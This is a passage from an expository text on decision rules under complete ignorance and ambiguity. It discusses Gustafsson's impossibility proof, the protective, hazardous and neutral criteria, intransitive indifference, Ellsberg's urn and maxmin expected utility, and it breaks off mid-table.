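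The proof uses transitivity only at step 5, to link two indifferences. An agent can therefore hold that A ~ B, B ~ C and C ≻ A while all its strict preferences are transitive. The coffee drinker who cares only about taste has the same pattern of preferences.

### What it costs to give up each condition

The following table shows how various rules avoid the contradiction.

| Condition given up | Rule | Ranking of A, B and C |
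|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-state invariance | Laplace, leximin | B ~ C, both above A |
| Strict dominance | Maximin, Hurwicz | A ~ B ~ C |
| Strict dominance and independence of added options | Minimax regret | A ~ B ~ C, but C ≻ A if B is unavailable |
| Transitivity of indifference | Protective criterion | A ~ B and B ~ C, but C ≻ A |
| Symmetry | Expected utility with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | A ~ B, both below C |

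Step 2 fails for Laplace's rule and leximin. Acts A = (2, 1) and B = (1, 2) have the same average, but after the second state is split in two, A averages 4/3 and B averages 5/3. With either rule, the agent's choice may therefore depend on an arbitrary description of the states.

*A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) accepts this drawback and proposes a broader family of rules. The agent gives one weight to an act's worst outcome, another to its second-worst, and so on up to the best, with the weights adding up to 1. If all the weights are positive, the rule satisfies strict dominance. Equal weights give the Laplace rule, and a cautious agent would put more weight on the worse outcomes.

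No positive weights can restore duplicate-state invariance. With three states, let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the weights on the worst, middle and best outcomes, summing to 1. A scores w₁ + w₂ + 2w₃ = 1 + w₃, and B scores w₁ + 2w₂ + 2w₃ = 1 + w₂ + w₃. The scores are equal only if w₂ = 0, which means ignoring the middle outcome, as the Hurwicz rule does.

Maskin shows that, without duplicate-state invariance, another axiom narrows the set of possible decision rules. Under this axiom, a state makes no difference to the choice if all the acts have equally good outcomes in it. Together with menu consistency, symmetry, strict dominance, continuity and linearity, this axiom leads to the Laplace rule. If the choice may depend only on how outcomes are ranked, and there are infinitely many levels to rank, the agent must instead use leximin or its optimistic counterpart, leximax, which starts from the best outcomes.

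Maximin and Hurwicz both imply A ~ C, because all three acts have a best outcome of 2 and a worst outcome of 1. An agent that uses either rule is indifferent between A and C, although C might turn out better and cannot turn out worse. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (2016) studies a rule that compares worst outcomes and, if they are equal, best outcomes. This rule still ranks A and C equally, and no complete and transitive ranking can refine maximin further without violating symmetry or duplicate-state invariance.

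Another repair is to discard every strictly dominated act before applying a rule, which Denœux calls the non-domination principle. Suppose A, B and C are all available. The agent discards A because C strictly dominates it, and maximin then permits B or C. Without C, nothing dominates A, and maximin permits A or B. The agent therefore rejects A in favour of B only when C is available, which violates menu consistency.

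Minimax regret has a similar problem. If only A and C are available, C has no regret in any state and A has a regret of 1 in S₂, so the agent prefers C. Adding B raises the best outcome in S₃ from 1 to 2, which gives C a regret of 1 there. All three acts then have the same maximum regret, so the agent no longer prefers C to A. With two acts, minimax regret always satisfies strict dominance, so its violations of that axiom result from its menu dependence.

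One can give up only independence of added options and keep the other axioms. For example, an agent could rank each act by how many of the available acts it strictly dominates. This ranking is complete and transitive within each menu, and it satisfies symmetry, duplicate-state invariance and strict dominance. But it is hard to take seriously as a guide to choice, because anyone could raise an act's rank by adding worse versions of it to the menu.

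The most familiar way to avoid the contradiction is to give up symmetry, as an agent with unequal probabilities does. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types* points out that symmetry rules out expected utility maximization unless the probabilities are equal. An agent that gives S₁ a probability of 1/2 and the other two states 1/4 each can satisfy the remaining four conditions. It rejects step 3 because B has its bad outcome in a more probable state than C does. Sinn's trees of cases and subcases produce these probabilities when S₂ and S₃ are subcases of one state. But the agent needs a reason to treat S₁ as more probable than S₃, and a completely ignorant agent has none.

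Step 5 fails under the protective criterion, a refinement of maximin that ignores states in which two acts have the same outcome. *Conjoint axiomatization of Min, DiscriMin and LexiMin* (Fortemps and Pirlot, 2004) confirms that the criterion's strict preferences are transitive, although its indifference is not.

The table omits one way to avoid the inconsistency, which is to weaken symmetry. When swapping two states turns one act into another, symmetry could require only that the agent strictly prefer neither act. The agent could then have preferential gaps between A and B and between B and C, strictly prefer C to A, and still fully satisfy transitivity. Gustafsson replies that nothing could justify a gap here, because any advantage of one act in one state is perfectly matched by an advantage of the other act in another state. He adds that one can assume completeness separately, as the classical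 rules do. The appeal to completeness succeeds against defenders of those rules. The claim about matching advantages is less convincing, because it assumes that the two states count equally, and an agent with no information about the states may have no view on whether they do.

### Whether the Laplace rule is worse than its rivals

Gustafsson mainly argues against Ken Binmore, who rejects the Laplace rule because it violates duplicate-state invariance. Binmore considers that axiom indispensable, along with symmetry, transitivity, independence of added options and dominance in every state. Gustafsson replies that the objection applies to every acceptable rule. An act that is never worse than another and sometimes better has an advantage and no disadvantage, which also seems to be the reason for accepting dominance in every state. Anyone who accepts strict dominance for this reason and keeps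 Binmore's other axioms has to give up duplicate-state invariance, and every acceptable rule then depends on how we divide up the states.

This is a good reply to Binmore, but the theorem doesn't determine which condition to reject. A defender of duplicate-state invariance, such as Maskin, could treat the proof as an argument against strict dominance. He would then have to explain why an ignorant agent should be indifferent between A and C, which seems harder than explaining why it should care how the states are listed.

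Gustafsson argues that symmetry doesn't presuppose the Laplace rule, because maximin, Hurwicz and minimax regret satisfy it too. Being indifferent between (2, 1) and (1, 2) looks like treating the two states as equally probable, but acting as if they were in this table doesn't commit an agent to doing so in others.

Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, notes that philosophers have contested several of the conditions. Some argue that a risk-averse agent may violate strict dominance, or that a polite one may violate independence of added options. A polite guest, for example, might leave the last slice of cake but take a slice if there are two. Schwarz thinks these objections don't undermine the theorem. An agent that cares only about its own immediate pleasure has no reason to make such exceptions, so it should be able to satisfy all five conditions if any agent can,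 and the proof shows that it can't.

Schwarz draws a more radical conclusion than Gustafsson. He suspects that every rule that doesn't use probabilities is terrible, and thinks this helps explain why rational agents always have probabilities. His example is a discarded plastic bag in a park. Someone offers you a million pounds unless the bag contains a red tetrahedron with certain letters on it in green ink, in which case you must pay a penny. Maximin requires you to refuse. However, the example is persuasive because we think such a tetrahedron is very unlikely, so it may only show that we are not completely ignorant about the bag.

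### How to individuate states

If the list of states is arbitrary, choices that depend on it are arbitrary too, and this is a problem even if every plausible rule depends on such a list. Gustafsson accepts this, but says that a non-arbitrary way to decide what counts as one state would remove the problem. He suggests treating two states as distinct if and only if some possible act has different outcomes in them. Two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them.

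The principle refers to possible acts because, if it referred only to available ones, the Laplace rule's choice between two acts could depend on which others were available. For example, if only (8, 2, 2) and (1, 7, 7) are available, each act has the same outcome in the last two states, so we merge those states and get averages of 5 and 4. If we add (0, 0, 1), which is worse than both in every state, we must separate the last two states because its outcomes there differ. The averages become 4 and 5, so the Laplace rule switches from (8, 2, 2) to (1, 7, 7).

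Gustafsson concedes that his principle would probably cause an explosion in the number of states. However we split a state, there is probably some possible act, such as a bet, whose outcome differs between the two parts. This might not matter if all states split evenly. In the investor's case, a possible bet on whether there is life on Mars would split each of the three economic scenarios in two but leave the stocks' averages unchanged.

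But states need not split evenly. Schwarz imagines someone who has seen 1,000 ravens, all black, and can win £1 either by betting that the next raven is black or by betting that it isn't. There are more ways for a raven not to be black than to be black, and possible acts could have different outcomes for each of them. Under Gustafsson's principle, the Laplace rule would therefore seem to rank the bet against black higher. Schwarz adds that the number of states is probably infinite, in which case it is unclear how to apply the rule.

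It is also unclear which acts are possible. If they include every assignment of outcomes to states, as in Savage's theory, then for any two states, some act distinguishes them, and Gustafsson's principle never requires merging states. The principle therefore needs a narrower notion of possible acts. *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* (Schipper 2016) discusses a related problem that arises when states are individuated differently, so that each state specifies the consequence of every action. The set of all assignments then includes incoherent acts, whose consequence in some state contradicts what that state specifies.

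Counting outcomes instead of states does not help. Suppose the agent gives equal probability to each distinct outcome an act might have. A and C can each lead to 1 or 2, so both have an expected utility of 1.5. As Gustafsson points out, this rule violates strict dominance.

Schwarz is more hopeful about the philosopher Roger White's proposal that two possibilities get equal probability exactly when the evidence is neutral between them. This avoids the bet against black ravens, since the 1,000 observations are evidence for black. The proposal's implications are less clear when there is no evidence. In the cydophines example, the evidence seems neutral between true and false, but also between the four logical relations, and these can't all be equally probable. Schwarz also concedes that the Laplace rule combined with White's proposal isn't really a rule for ignorance, because it requires the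 agent to adopt probabilities and act on them.

### If indifference need not be transitive

Gustafsson's defence of the Laplace rule assumes that indifference is transitive. Without that assumption, a simple rule satisfies all the other axioms: strictly prefer an act to any act it strictly dominates, and otherwise be indifferent. Swapping two states never makes an act dominate the original, so symmetry holds. Neither splitting a state nor adding options changes which acts dominate which. Strict preference is transitive, because if x dominates y and y dominates z, then x dominates z.

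So someone who requires only quasi-transitivity can accept Gustafsson's claim that every plausible rule depends on how we divide up the states only if they have another reason to reject the rules that don't. If they have none, Binmore's objection counts against the Laplace rule again, because an agent can avoid this dependence without violating strict dominance.

The simple rule ranks very few acts, which is an obvious weakness. It is indifferent between accepting and refusing the offer about the plastic bag, and would remain so if the prize were a billion pounds. *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption* (2013) suggests that this weakness may be hard to avoid. It studies agents whose preferences need only be quasi-transitive and whose judgements about outcomes and about likelihood do not share a common scale. When no state is more likely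 than another, its axioms let such an agent rank acts only by dominance. Adding completeness and full transitivity does not help, because the agent must then decide by the most plausible state, using the next most plausible only to break ties, and complete ignorance does not order the states by plausibility.

The protective criterion ranks more acts than dominance does, because it compares outcomes across different states. But it is pessimistic like maximin, and would have an agent give up the chance of the million pounds to avoid the risk of losing a penny.

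## Giving up the transitivity of indifference

Gustafsson's proof uses transitivity only to join two indifferences. Four decades earlier, Cohen and Jaffray's *Rational Behavior under Complete Ignorance* (1980) had examined what happens without that step. They required transitivity only of strict preference and found that every criterion their axioms allow has intransitive indifference.

### Events without a list of states

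Savage starts with a list of states and treats events as sets of states, whereas Cohen and Jaffray start with the events. They do this because, as Cohen, Chateauneuf and colleagues (2011) explain in *Tribute to Jean-Yves Jaffray*, an agent in complete ignorance has no probabilities and no obvious set of states. The events form an algebra, so the agent can negate any event and join any two with "and" or "or". The algebra is also atomless, so any possible event can be divided into smaller ones. A list of states is therefore only one way of dividing the possibilities, and a finer division always exists.

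Cohen and Jaffray's first axioms require consistency across different lists of states, and have much the same effect as symmetry and duplicate-state invariance. The other axioms are transitivity of strict preference and monotonicity, which allows the agent to strictly prefer an act that dominates another.

The criteria that remain are also incompatible with personal probabilities, that is, with degrees of belief like those in Savage's theorem. To see why, we can read the acts in Gustafsson's proof as bets with a prize of 2 and a consolation prize of 1. A = (2, 1, 1) is a bet on S₁, B = (1, 2, 2) is a bet on "S₂ or S₃", and C = (2, 2, 1) is a bet on "S₁ or S₂". If the agent had probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, indifference between A and B would require p₁ = p₂ + p₃, and indifference between B and C would require p₂ + p₃ = p₁ + p₂. Together these give p₂ = 0. The agent would then have no reason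 to prefer C to A, because C differs from A only by also winning in S₂.

Jaffray and Wakker (1994), in *Decision Making with Belief Functions*, say that under complete ignorance such an agent can judge an event only as provable, impossible or undetermined. "S₁" and "S₁ or S₂" are both undetermined, although the second event includes the first. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, similarly holds that a completely ignorant agent gives the same degree of belief to any contingent outcome and to each of its contingent parts, which no probability distribution allows.

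Jaffray and Wakker regard a uniform distribution as highly structured information rather than an expression of total ignorance. If an unknown number between 0 and 1 is uniformly distributed, its square is not. Suppose the number is the length in metres of a square's side. The side is shorter than half a metre exactly when the area is less than a quarter of a square metre. This event has probability 1/2 if the side is uniformly distributed, but 1/4 if the area is.

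Jaffray and Wakker assume preferences are complete and transitive, and they require indifference between acts with the same range of outcomes. This makes C exactly as good as A. But the reason to prefer C is that it wins whenever A does, and their three truth values can't express this relation because they describe one event at a time. An agent can know that the relation holds without knowing anything else about either event.

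### Why the best and worst outcomes come first

Cohen and Jaffray also showed that the remaining criteria depend, to a first approximation, only on an act's best and worst outcomes, weighted as in the Hurwicz rule. The events in which the outcomes occur have only a second-order effect. Arrow and Hurwicz's axioms exclude even this effect, because they require indifference to be transitive.

Strict dominance and quasi-transitivity alone do not lead to this result. The rule of preferring one act to another only when it dominates the other satisfies both conditions but gives the extremes no special role. The result can arise if we also assume that when the agent is indifferent between two acts, raising every outcome of one by the same amount, however small, always makes the agent prefer it.

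1. The agent is indifferent between B and C, so it prefers B with 0.01 added to every outcome to C.
2. Adding 0.01 to every outcome of both A and B preserves their pattern, so the agent is indifferent between these raised acts too. It therefore prefers A with 0.02 added to B with 0.01 added.
3. Strict preference is transitive, so the agent prefers A with 0.02 added to C.

The agent prefers C to A, but adding 0.02, or any smaller positive amount, to every outcome of A would reverse this preference. The same argument applies to any two acts with the same best and worst outcomes. For example, the agent prefers (22, 76, 75) to (22, 76, 25) because the first dominates the second. But it prefers (22.01, 76.01, 25.01) to both, so it would accept 49.99 less in the third state to gain 0.01 in each of the other two.

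An agent of this kind satisfies strict dominance, but only by using the intermediate outcomes to break ties. Anyone who rejects the Hurwicz rule because it ignores those outcomes will probably not find this much better.

Jaffray later used some of the same axioms for decisions that an agent can analyse only in part. In *How to Deal with Partially Analyzed Acts?*, Jaffray and Jeleva give the example of farmers who might grow genetically modified crops. If the crops do not contaminate other plants, income depends on the weather and the market, and there are data on both. But nobody can say precisely how plausible contamination is or what it would cost. The model uses expected utility for the part of the act that the agent has analysed, and only the best and worst outcomes for the rest. It assumes complete and transitive preferences, which loses little because the agent knows only the range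 of outcomes in the unanalysed part and could not compare acts there state by state.

### Savage's independence axiom

*Approximations of rational criteria under complete ignorance and the independence axiom* (Cohen and Jaffray, 1983) makes the idea of a first approximation precise by defining what it means for a criterion to almost have a property. Rational criteria depend almost entirely on the bounds of an act's outcomes, and they can have almost transitive indifference. For example, the agent prefers one of A and C to the other, but any uniform raise in the outcomes of the less preferred act would end that preference.

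The paper then adds Savage's independence axiom, the sure-thing principle, under which states where two acts have the same outcome do not affect their ranking. This excludes the usual compromises between optimism and pessimism. For example, the Hurwicz rule with α = 0.5 gives the act (0, 3, k) a score of 1.5 whether k is 1 or 3, but it gives (1, 1, k) a score of 1 when k = 1 and 2 when k = 3. Changing k, the outcome both acts share in the third state, therefore reverses their ranking. A similar example can be constructed for every α strictly between 0 and 1.

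Maximin also violates the axiom, but less seriously. It ranks (1, 1, k) higher when k is 1 or 3, but ranks the two acts equally when k = −5. Changing a shared outcome can turn a strict maximin preference into a tie but cannot reverse it. The same is true of maximax, which ranks acts by their best outcomes.

This fits Cohen and Jaffray's finding that if a criterion satisfies Savage's axiom and has almost transitive indifference, maximin or maximax must approximate it, at least in part. Toulet (1986), in *Complete ignorance and independence axiom*, obtained a related result for agents that may be unable to compare some acts. The axioms are compatible, but such an agent can show only zones of pure optimism, pure pessimism or indecision. Maskin's agents, which ignore the distances between outcomes, were also driven to extremes, so at least two different sets of assumptions seem to have this effect.

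### The protective criterion and its relatives

The protective criterion satisfies Savage's axiom exactly. Barberà and Jackson (1988) proposed it in *Maximin, leximin, and the protective criterion* for welfare economics, where the columns of the table stand for people instead of states. An agent using the criterion compares two acts by ignoring the states where they have the same outcome, then comparing the worst outcomes that remain. The agent strictly prefers the act whose worst remaining outcome is better, and is indifferent if these outcomes are equally good.

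- A = (2, 1, 1) and B = (1, 2, 2) differ in every state, and each has a worst outcome of 1. So A ~ B.
- B = (1, 2, 2) and C = (2, 2, 1) agree in S₂. Deleting it leaves (1, 2) and (2, 1), so B ~ C.
- A and C agree in S₁ and S₃. Deleting those states leaves 1 for A and 2 for C, so C ≻ A.

Fortemps and Pirlot give an equivalent definition that makes it easier to see why only strict preference is transitive. At a given level t, a state is bad for an act if the act yields t or less there. The agent compares two acts at the lowest level where their sets of bad states differ. It prefers the first act if its set is a proper subset of the second's, and is indifferent if neither set contains the other. If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then at the lowest level where the three sets are not all the same, X's set is contained in Y's and Y's in Z's, and at least one of them is a proper subset. X's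 set is therefore a proper subset of Z's, so the agent prefers X to Z. For A, B and C, the sets at level 1 are {S₂, S₃}, {S₁} and {S₃}. C's set is a proper subset of A's, but B's overlaps with neither, so the agent prefers C to A and is indifferent between B and each of them.

Comparing acts in pairs could have produced cycles. *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption* gives an example with three equally likely states and a rule that prefers the act more likely to do better than the other. The rule prefers (3, 2, 1) to (2, 1, 3), (2, 1, 3) to (1, 3, 2), and (1, 3, 2) to (3, 2, 1).

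Fortemps and Pirlot also prove that the protective criterion is the same as an ordering called "no reason for regret". This ordering ranks X above Y if X does better than Y in some state s and, in every state where X does worse, X still yields more than Y yields in s. The idea has some appeal when the outcomes go to different people rather than occurring in different states. Someone who gets 2 instead of 100 is still better off than the person who would have got 1 under the alternative, and who might have vetoed it. The idea seems less persuasive for states. An agent that chose a certain 2 over (1, 100) and finds itself in the second state has missed out on 98 and will never experience the first state.

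Congar and Maniquet (2010), in *A trichotomy of attitudes for decision-making under complete ignorance*, proved that only three criteria satisfy quasi-transitivity, Savage's independence, duplicate-state invariance, a strong version of dominance and invariance to changes of scale. These are the protective, hazardous and neutral criteria. Like the protective criterion, the hazardous criterion deletes the states where two acts have the same outcome, but it then compares the best remaining outcomes. The neutral criterion ranks one act strictly above another only if both the protective and the hazardous criterion do.

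The differences appear in two earlier examples, the offer about the plastic bag (a likely gain of a million pounds at the risk of losing a penny) and the investor's four stocks. For the stocks, the table lists each one to which no other is strictly preferred.

| Criterion | Offer about the plastic bag | Stocks permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Protective | Refuse | A |
| Hazardous | Accept | C |
| Neutral | Indifferent | A, C and D |

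No two stocks pay the same in any scenario, so the protective criterion agrees with maximin here, and the hazardous criterion agrees with maximax. The neutral criterion rejects only B, the minimax-regret choice, because D's worst and best payoffs are both better than B's. All three criteria prefer D to B, although D does not dominate B. Preferences of this kind must depend on the strong dominance axiom, since the simple rule based on dominance satisfies the other four conditions and leaves D and B tied.

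An agent that permits every act to which no other is strictly preferred violates menu consistency. The protective criterion, for example, permits B and C when A, B and C are available, but A and B when C is not. This violation is milder than minimax regret's. Adding an act can rule out an old one, but it can never make a rejected act permissible, because the act preferred to it is still on the menu. So nobody could get this investor to choose a rejected stock by adding others.

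### Differences too small to notice

The best-known explanation of intransitive indifference is an inability to perceive small differences, rather than ignorance. The coffee drinker's indifference is intransitive because she can't taste a difference of one lump of sugar. Duncan Luce introduced semiorders in 1956 to describe such cases. Fishburn's 1970 survey, *Intransitive Indifference in Preference Theory*, covered work on the subject in consumer preference, expected utility and social choice.

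With finitely many options, a semiorder amounts to a number f(x) for each option and a fixed threshold. The agent strictly prefers x to y exactly when f(x) exceeds f(y) by more than the threshold. For the coffee drinker, f counts lumps and the threshold is one lump. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2005), in *On some ordinal models for decision making under uncertainty*, define semiorders as complete relations that satisfy two conditions, which we can state in terms of strict preference:

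- The Ferrers condition: if w ≻ x and y ≻ z, then w ≻ z or y ≻ x.
- Semi-transitivity: if x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then for any option w, x ≻ w or w ≻ z.

An interval order is a complete relation that satisfies the Ferrers condition but need not satisfy semi-transitivity. Its threshold may vary from option to option. A fixed threshold also implies the Ferrers condition. Suppose f(w) exceeds f(x), and f(y) exceeds f(z), by more than the threshold. If f(x) is at least as high as f(z), then f(w) also exceeds f(z) by more than the threshold. If f(x) is lower than f(z), then f(y) also exceeds f(x) by more than the threshold.

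The protective criterion violates this condition. We can see this by comparing a fourth act, D = (1, 1, 2), a bet on S₃, with the other three.

| Comparison | States where the acts differ | Worst remaining outcomes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and A | S₂ | 2 and 1 | C ≻ A |
| B and D | S₂ | 2 and 1 | B ≻ D |
| C and D | All | 1 and 1 | C ~ D |
| B and A | All | 1 and 1 | B ~ A |

Since C ≻ A and B ≻ D, the Ferrers condition would require C ≻ D or B ≻ A, and neither holds. So no thresholds, even varying ones, can account for these preferences. The size of the differences doesn't matter, since all four results would be the same if we replaced every 2 in the four acts with a million.

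Any criterion that satisfies Gustafsson's other four axioms has the same problem as the protective criterion. Strict dominance requires C ≻ A and B ≻ D. Symmetry and duplicate-state invariance require B ~ A, as in Gustafsson's proof. They also require C ~ D, since merging S₁ and S₂ turns C and D into (2, 1) and (1, 2). The four axioms are therefore inconsistent with the Ferrers condition as well as with transitivity. Someone who gives up transitivity to keep them cannot defend the choice by pointing out that people fail to notice small differences, because ignorance produces a different pattern of indifference.

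### Is it indifference or a gap?

An agent that uses the protective criterion has no strict preference between B = (1, 2, 2) and C = (2, 2, 1). To apply the sweetening test, we can improve C in several ways, and the agent strictly prefers each improved version to C.

| Improved version of C | Its worst remaining outcome | B's worst remaining outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.1, 2.1, 1.1) | 1.1 | 1 | Preferred to B |
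| (2, 2, 1.1) | 1.1 | 1 | Preferred to B |
| (2.1, 2, 1) | 1 | 1 | Still tied with B |
| (1,000,000, 2, 1) | 1 | 1 | Still tied with B |

Under the protective criterion, whether an improvement settles the choice depends on the state in which it comes. If the agent's indifference were transitive, every one of these improvements would have settled it. Their size doesn't explain why they didn't, because if they had merely been too small to notice, a million would have been enough.

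Van Hees and colleagues showed that a failed sweetening test is compatible with either a gap or intransitive indifference. We can always redescribe intransitive indifference as a gap. To do this, we keep all the agent's strict preferences but count X as at least as preferable as Y only if the agent strictly prefers X or they are the same act. The new relation is transitive because strict preference is, and every tie between different acts becomes a gap. The agent still permits the same acts from every menu, so we can't tell from its choices which description is right.

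The decision therefore depends on what we want "indifference" to mean. If it means that two acts are equally good, each should be able to replace the other in any comparison. No two different acts meet this standard under the protective criterion, at least if outcomes can always be improved. When X and Y tie, there is a state where Y has its worst remaining outcome and X does better. Improving X in that state gives an act that the agent prefers to X but not to Y. If a preference is a judgement about which option is better, these ties look like gaps in the ranking, because "exactly as good as" can hardly be intransitive. Fortemps and Pirlot's definition also suggests gaps, since two acts tie when neither act's set of bad states contains the other's, and such sets are a standard example of things that an ordering leaves unranked.

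There is some reason to call the relation indifference. Under the protective and hazardous criteria, raising every outcome of an act by the same small amount always breaks a tie, whereas a slightly higher salary does not settle the choice between the law firm and the orchestra. Gustafsson's argument from matching advantages also applies to a case like B and C.

The neutral criterion has no such defence. It makes the agent indifferent between accepting and refusing the offer about the plastic bag. If someone paid the agent £1,000 to refuse, the protective criterion would still favour refusing and the hazardous criterion would still favour accepting. The tie would remain, so the agent's supposed indifference is really a gap in its preferences.

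It seems better to call the relation a gap, at least for the neutral criterion and probably for all three. This also changes how we should read Cohen and Jaffray's main result, because intransitive indifference is unavoidable only if every absence of strict preference counts as indifference. Toulet allowed for acts that the agent cannot compare. Nehring's *A Theory of Rational Choice under Ignorance* (2000) starts from incomplete preferences and treats complete ignorance as the limiting case of an agent with a set of acceptable priors. Whether we call the relation indifference or a gap may also affect whether the agent should think it can swap two tied acts without loss, which matters for trades that could exploit it.

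Under either name, no utility function represents these preferences in the usual sense that X ≽ Y exactly when u(X) ≥ u(Y). If the ties are indifferences, they require u(A) = u(B) = u(C), but the strict preference requires u(C) > u(A). If they are gaps, no such function can represent them, because any two numbers are comparable. For finitely many acts, there is always a function that gives the preferred act the higher number. The sum of the outcomes does this for our four acts, with 4 for A and D and 5 for B and C. But it also ranks B above A, which the agent does not accept.

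Using two probability functions works better than using one. Suppose one prior gives the three states probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The chances of winning the 2 are then as follows.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prior | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second prior | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Both priors favour C over A and B over D, and they disagree about every other pair. An agent that follows the unanimity rule, strictly preferring an act only when both priors favour it, therefore has the same strict preferences among these acts as one that uses the protective criterion. The two rules differ on some other acts. The protective criterion ranks a certain 2 above (1, 1,000,000, 1,000,000), whereas both priors favour the gamble.

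## Ambiguity with complete preferences

Under the unanimity rule, an agent has no strict preference between two acts when its priors disagree about them. But an agent with several priors can instead give each act a number that depends on the whole set of priors, and rank acts by that number. Its preferences are then complete and transitive, so if it is not maximizing expected utility, it must violate some other axiom. Economists developed most models of this kind to accommodate a pattern of choices that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961.

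### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Exactly 30 are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and the agent can win $100 by betting on its colour.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | Between 1/3 and 1 |
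| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Ellsberg expected people to prefer red to black, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, report that experimenters have confirmed these choices are typical.

No single probability distribution fits these preferences. Suppose the agent gives the three colours probabilities r, b and y. Preferring red to black requires r > b. Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" requires b + y > r + y, and therefore b > r. The agent's utility function makes no difference, because every bet has the same two outcomes. In Allais's case, by contrast, the probabilities were known and no utility function fitted the choices.

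The usual explanation is that people prefer a known chance to an unknown one, which economists call ambiguity aversion. People prefer to bet on red even though the possible chances of drawing black are centred on 1/3 and nothing suggests that there are more yellow balls than black ones.

The choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, and Gilboa and colleagues point out that the violation concerns what the bets pay if the ball is yellow. The bets on red and on black both pay nothing in that case. If both instead pay $100 on yellow, they become bets on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", and under the principle the agent should rank them in the same order as before. Most people reverse the order, because adding yellow gives the bet on black a known chance of winning but makes the chance for the bet on red unknown.

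### Maxmin expected utility

An agent with maxmin expected utility ranks each act by its lowest expected utility over a set of priors Π:

V(a) = min Σ p(s)·u(a, s),

where the sum runs over the states and the minimum over the priors p in Π.

In Ellsberg's urn, the natural set contains every distribution with probability 1/3 for red, q for black and 2/3 − q for yellow, where q lies between 0 and 2/3. With utility 1 for winning and 0 for losing, the bets score as follows.

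| Bet | Expected utility | Lowest value | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | Every q |
| Black | q | 0 | q = 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − q | 1/3 | q = 2/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | Every q |

The agent therefore makes both of the typical choices. It avoids the contradiction because it evaluates the bet on black as if there were no black balls, and the bet on "red or yellow" as if there were no yellow ones.

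The agent also makes both choices with a narrower range for q, as long as the range extends below and above 1/3. If q lies between 0.3 and 0.4, for example, black scores 0.3 against about 0.33 for red, and "red or yellow" scores 0.6 against about 0.67 for "black or yellow".

### The axioms behind maxmin expected utility

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatized the rule in 1989. Their agent ranks acts whose outcomes may be lotteries with known probabilities. This makes it possible to mix two acts: an even mixture of f and g gives, in each state, an even chance of f's outcome there and g's outcome there. A constant act gives the same outcome, or the same lottery, in every state. The axioms are:

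- The agent's ranking of acts is complete and transitive.
- Independence for constant acts: mixing two acts with a constant act, in the same proportion, does not change their ranking.
- Continuity: if f ≻ g ≻ h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture of them is worse.
- Monotonicity: if f's outcome is at least as good as g's in every state, then f ≽ g.
- Preference for hedging: if the agent is indifferent between two acts, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.
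- The agent is not indifferent between everything.

Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there are a utility function and a set of priors for which the agent maximizes its lowest expected utility across the set. The utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. The set is also unique if it must be closed and convex, meaning it contains its limits and all weighted averages of its members.

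The urn shows why Gilboa and Schmeidler had to restrict independence. The agent strictly prefers red to black. If each bet is mixed evenly with a bet on yellow, the mixture of red and yellow wins with probability (1 − q)/2, which may be as low as 1/6. The mixture of black and yellow wins with probability 1/3 whatever q is, so the agent prefers the mixture that contains black. Mixing with a constant act cannot cause such a reversal, because it adds the same amount to both acts under every prior.

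This also illustrates hedging. Bets on black and on yellow each score 0, but an even mixture of the two scores 1/3, the same as a bet on red. Milnor's convexity axiom, which led to maximin under complete ignorance, expresses the same idea.

To derive the minimum from the axioms, we treat acts as lists of utilities and let V(f) be the guaranteed utility that the agent finds exactly as good as f.

1. By independence for constant acts, adding an amount to f's utility in every state adds the same amount to V(f), and multiplying all of f's utilities by a positive number multiplies V(f) by that number.
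2. An even mixture of f and g is worth at least the average of V(f) and V(g). If the two are equal, this is the hedging axiom. If not, we can raise every outcome of the worse act until they are equal, apply the axiom, and use step 1 to subtract the raise again.
3. V is therefore concave, so for each act f there is a linear function that equals V at f and is never below V anywhere else. By monotonicity and step 1, the weights in this function are non-negative and add up to 1, so they are a prior.
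4. Collect all these priors. Every one of them gives f an expected utility of at least V(f), and one gives it exactly V(f). So V(f) is the lowest expected utility over the set.

### Weighting the worst and best expectations

*Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (Pittarelli, 2013) gives an example in which maxmin expected utility seems too pessimistic. One act has an expected utility between 4.8 and 6, and the other between 4.7 and 950. A maxmin agent must choose the first because its minimum expected utility is 0.1 higher.

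A natural remedy is to extend the Hurwicz rule to sets of priors. The agent ranks each act by α times its highest expected utility across the set plus (1 − α) times its lowest, where α again measures optimism. In this example, the agent prefers the second act whenever α is above about 0.0001.

In Ellsberg's urn, black scores 2α/3 and "red or yellow" scores (1 + 2α)/3, while the other two bets still score 1/3 and 2/3. The agent makes the typical choices if α is below 1/2. At 1/2 it is indifferent within each pair, and above 1/2 it prefers the bets with unknown chances. The rule still satisfies independence for constant acts, but it can violate the hedging axiom whenever α is above 0.

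Pittarelli also gives an example in which the agent knows more than one probability. In a container of objects, 70% are black and 30% white, while 60% are spheres and 40% cylinders. The agent does not know how colour and shape are related, so the proportion of black spheres could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. The agent must guess both the colour and the shape of a randomly selected object. Guessing "white sphere" yields a utility of 540 if right and −50 if wrong, and the stakes for the other guesses are much smaller.

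| Guess | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|
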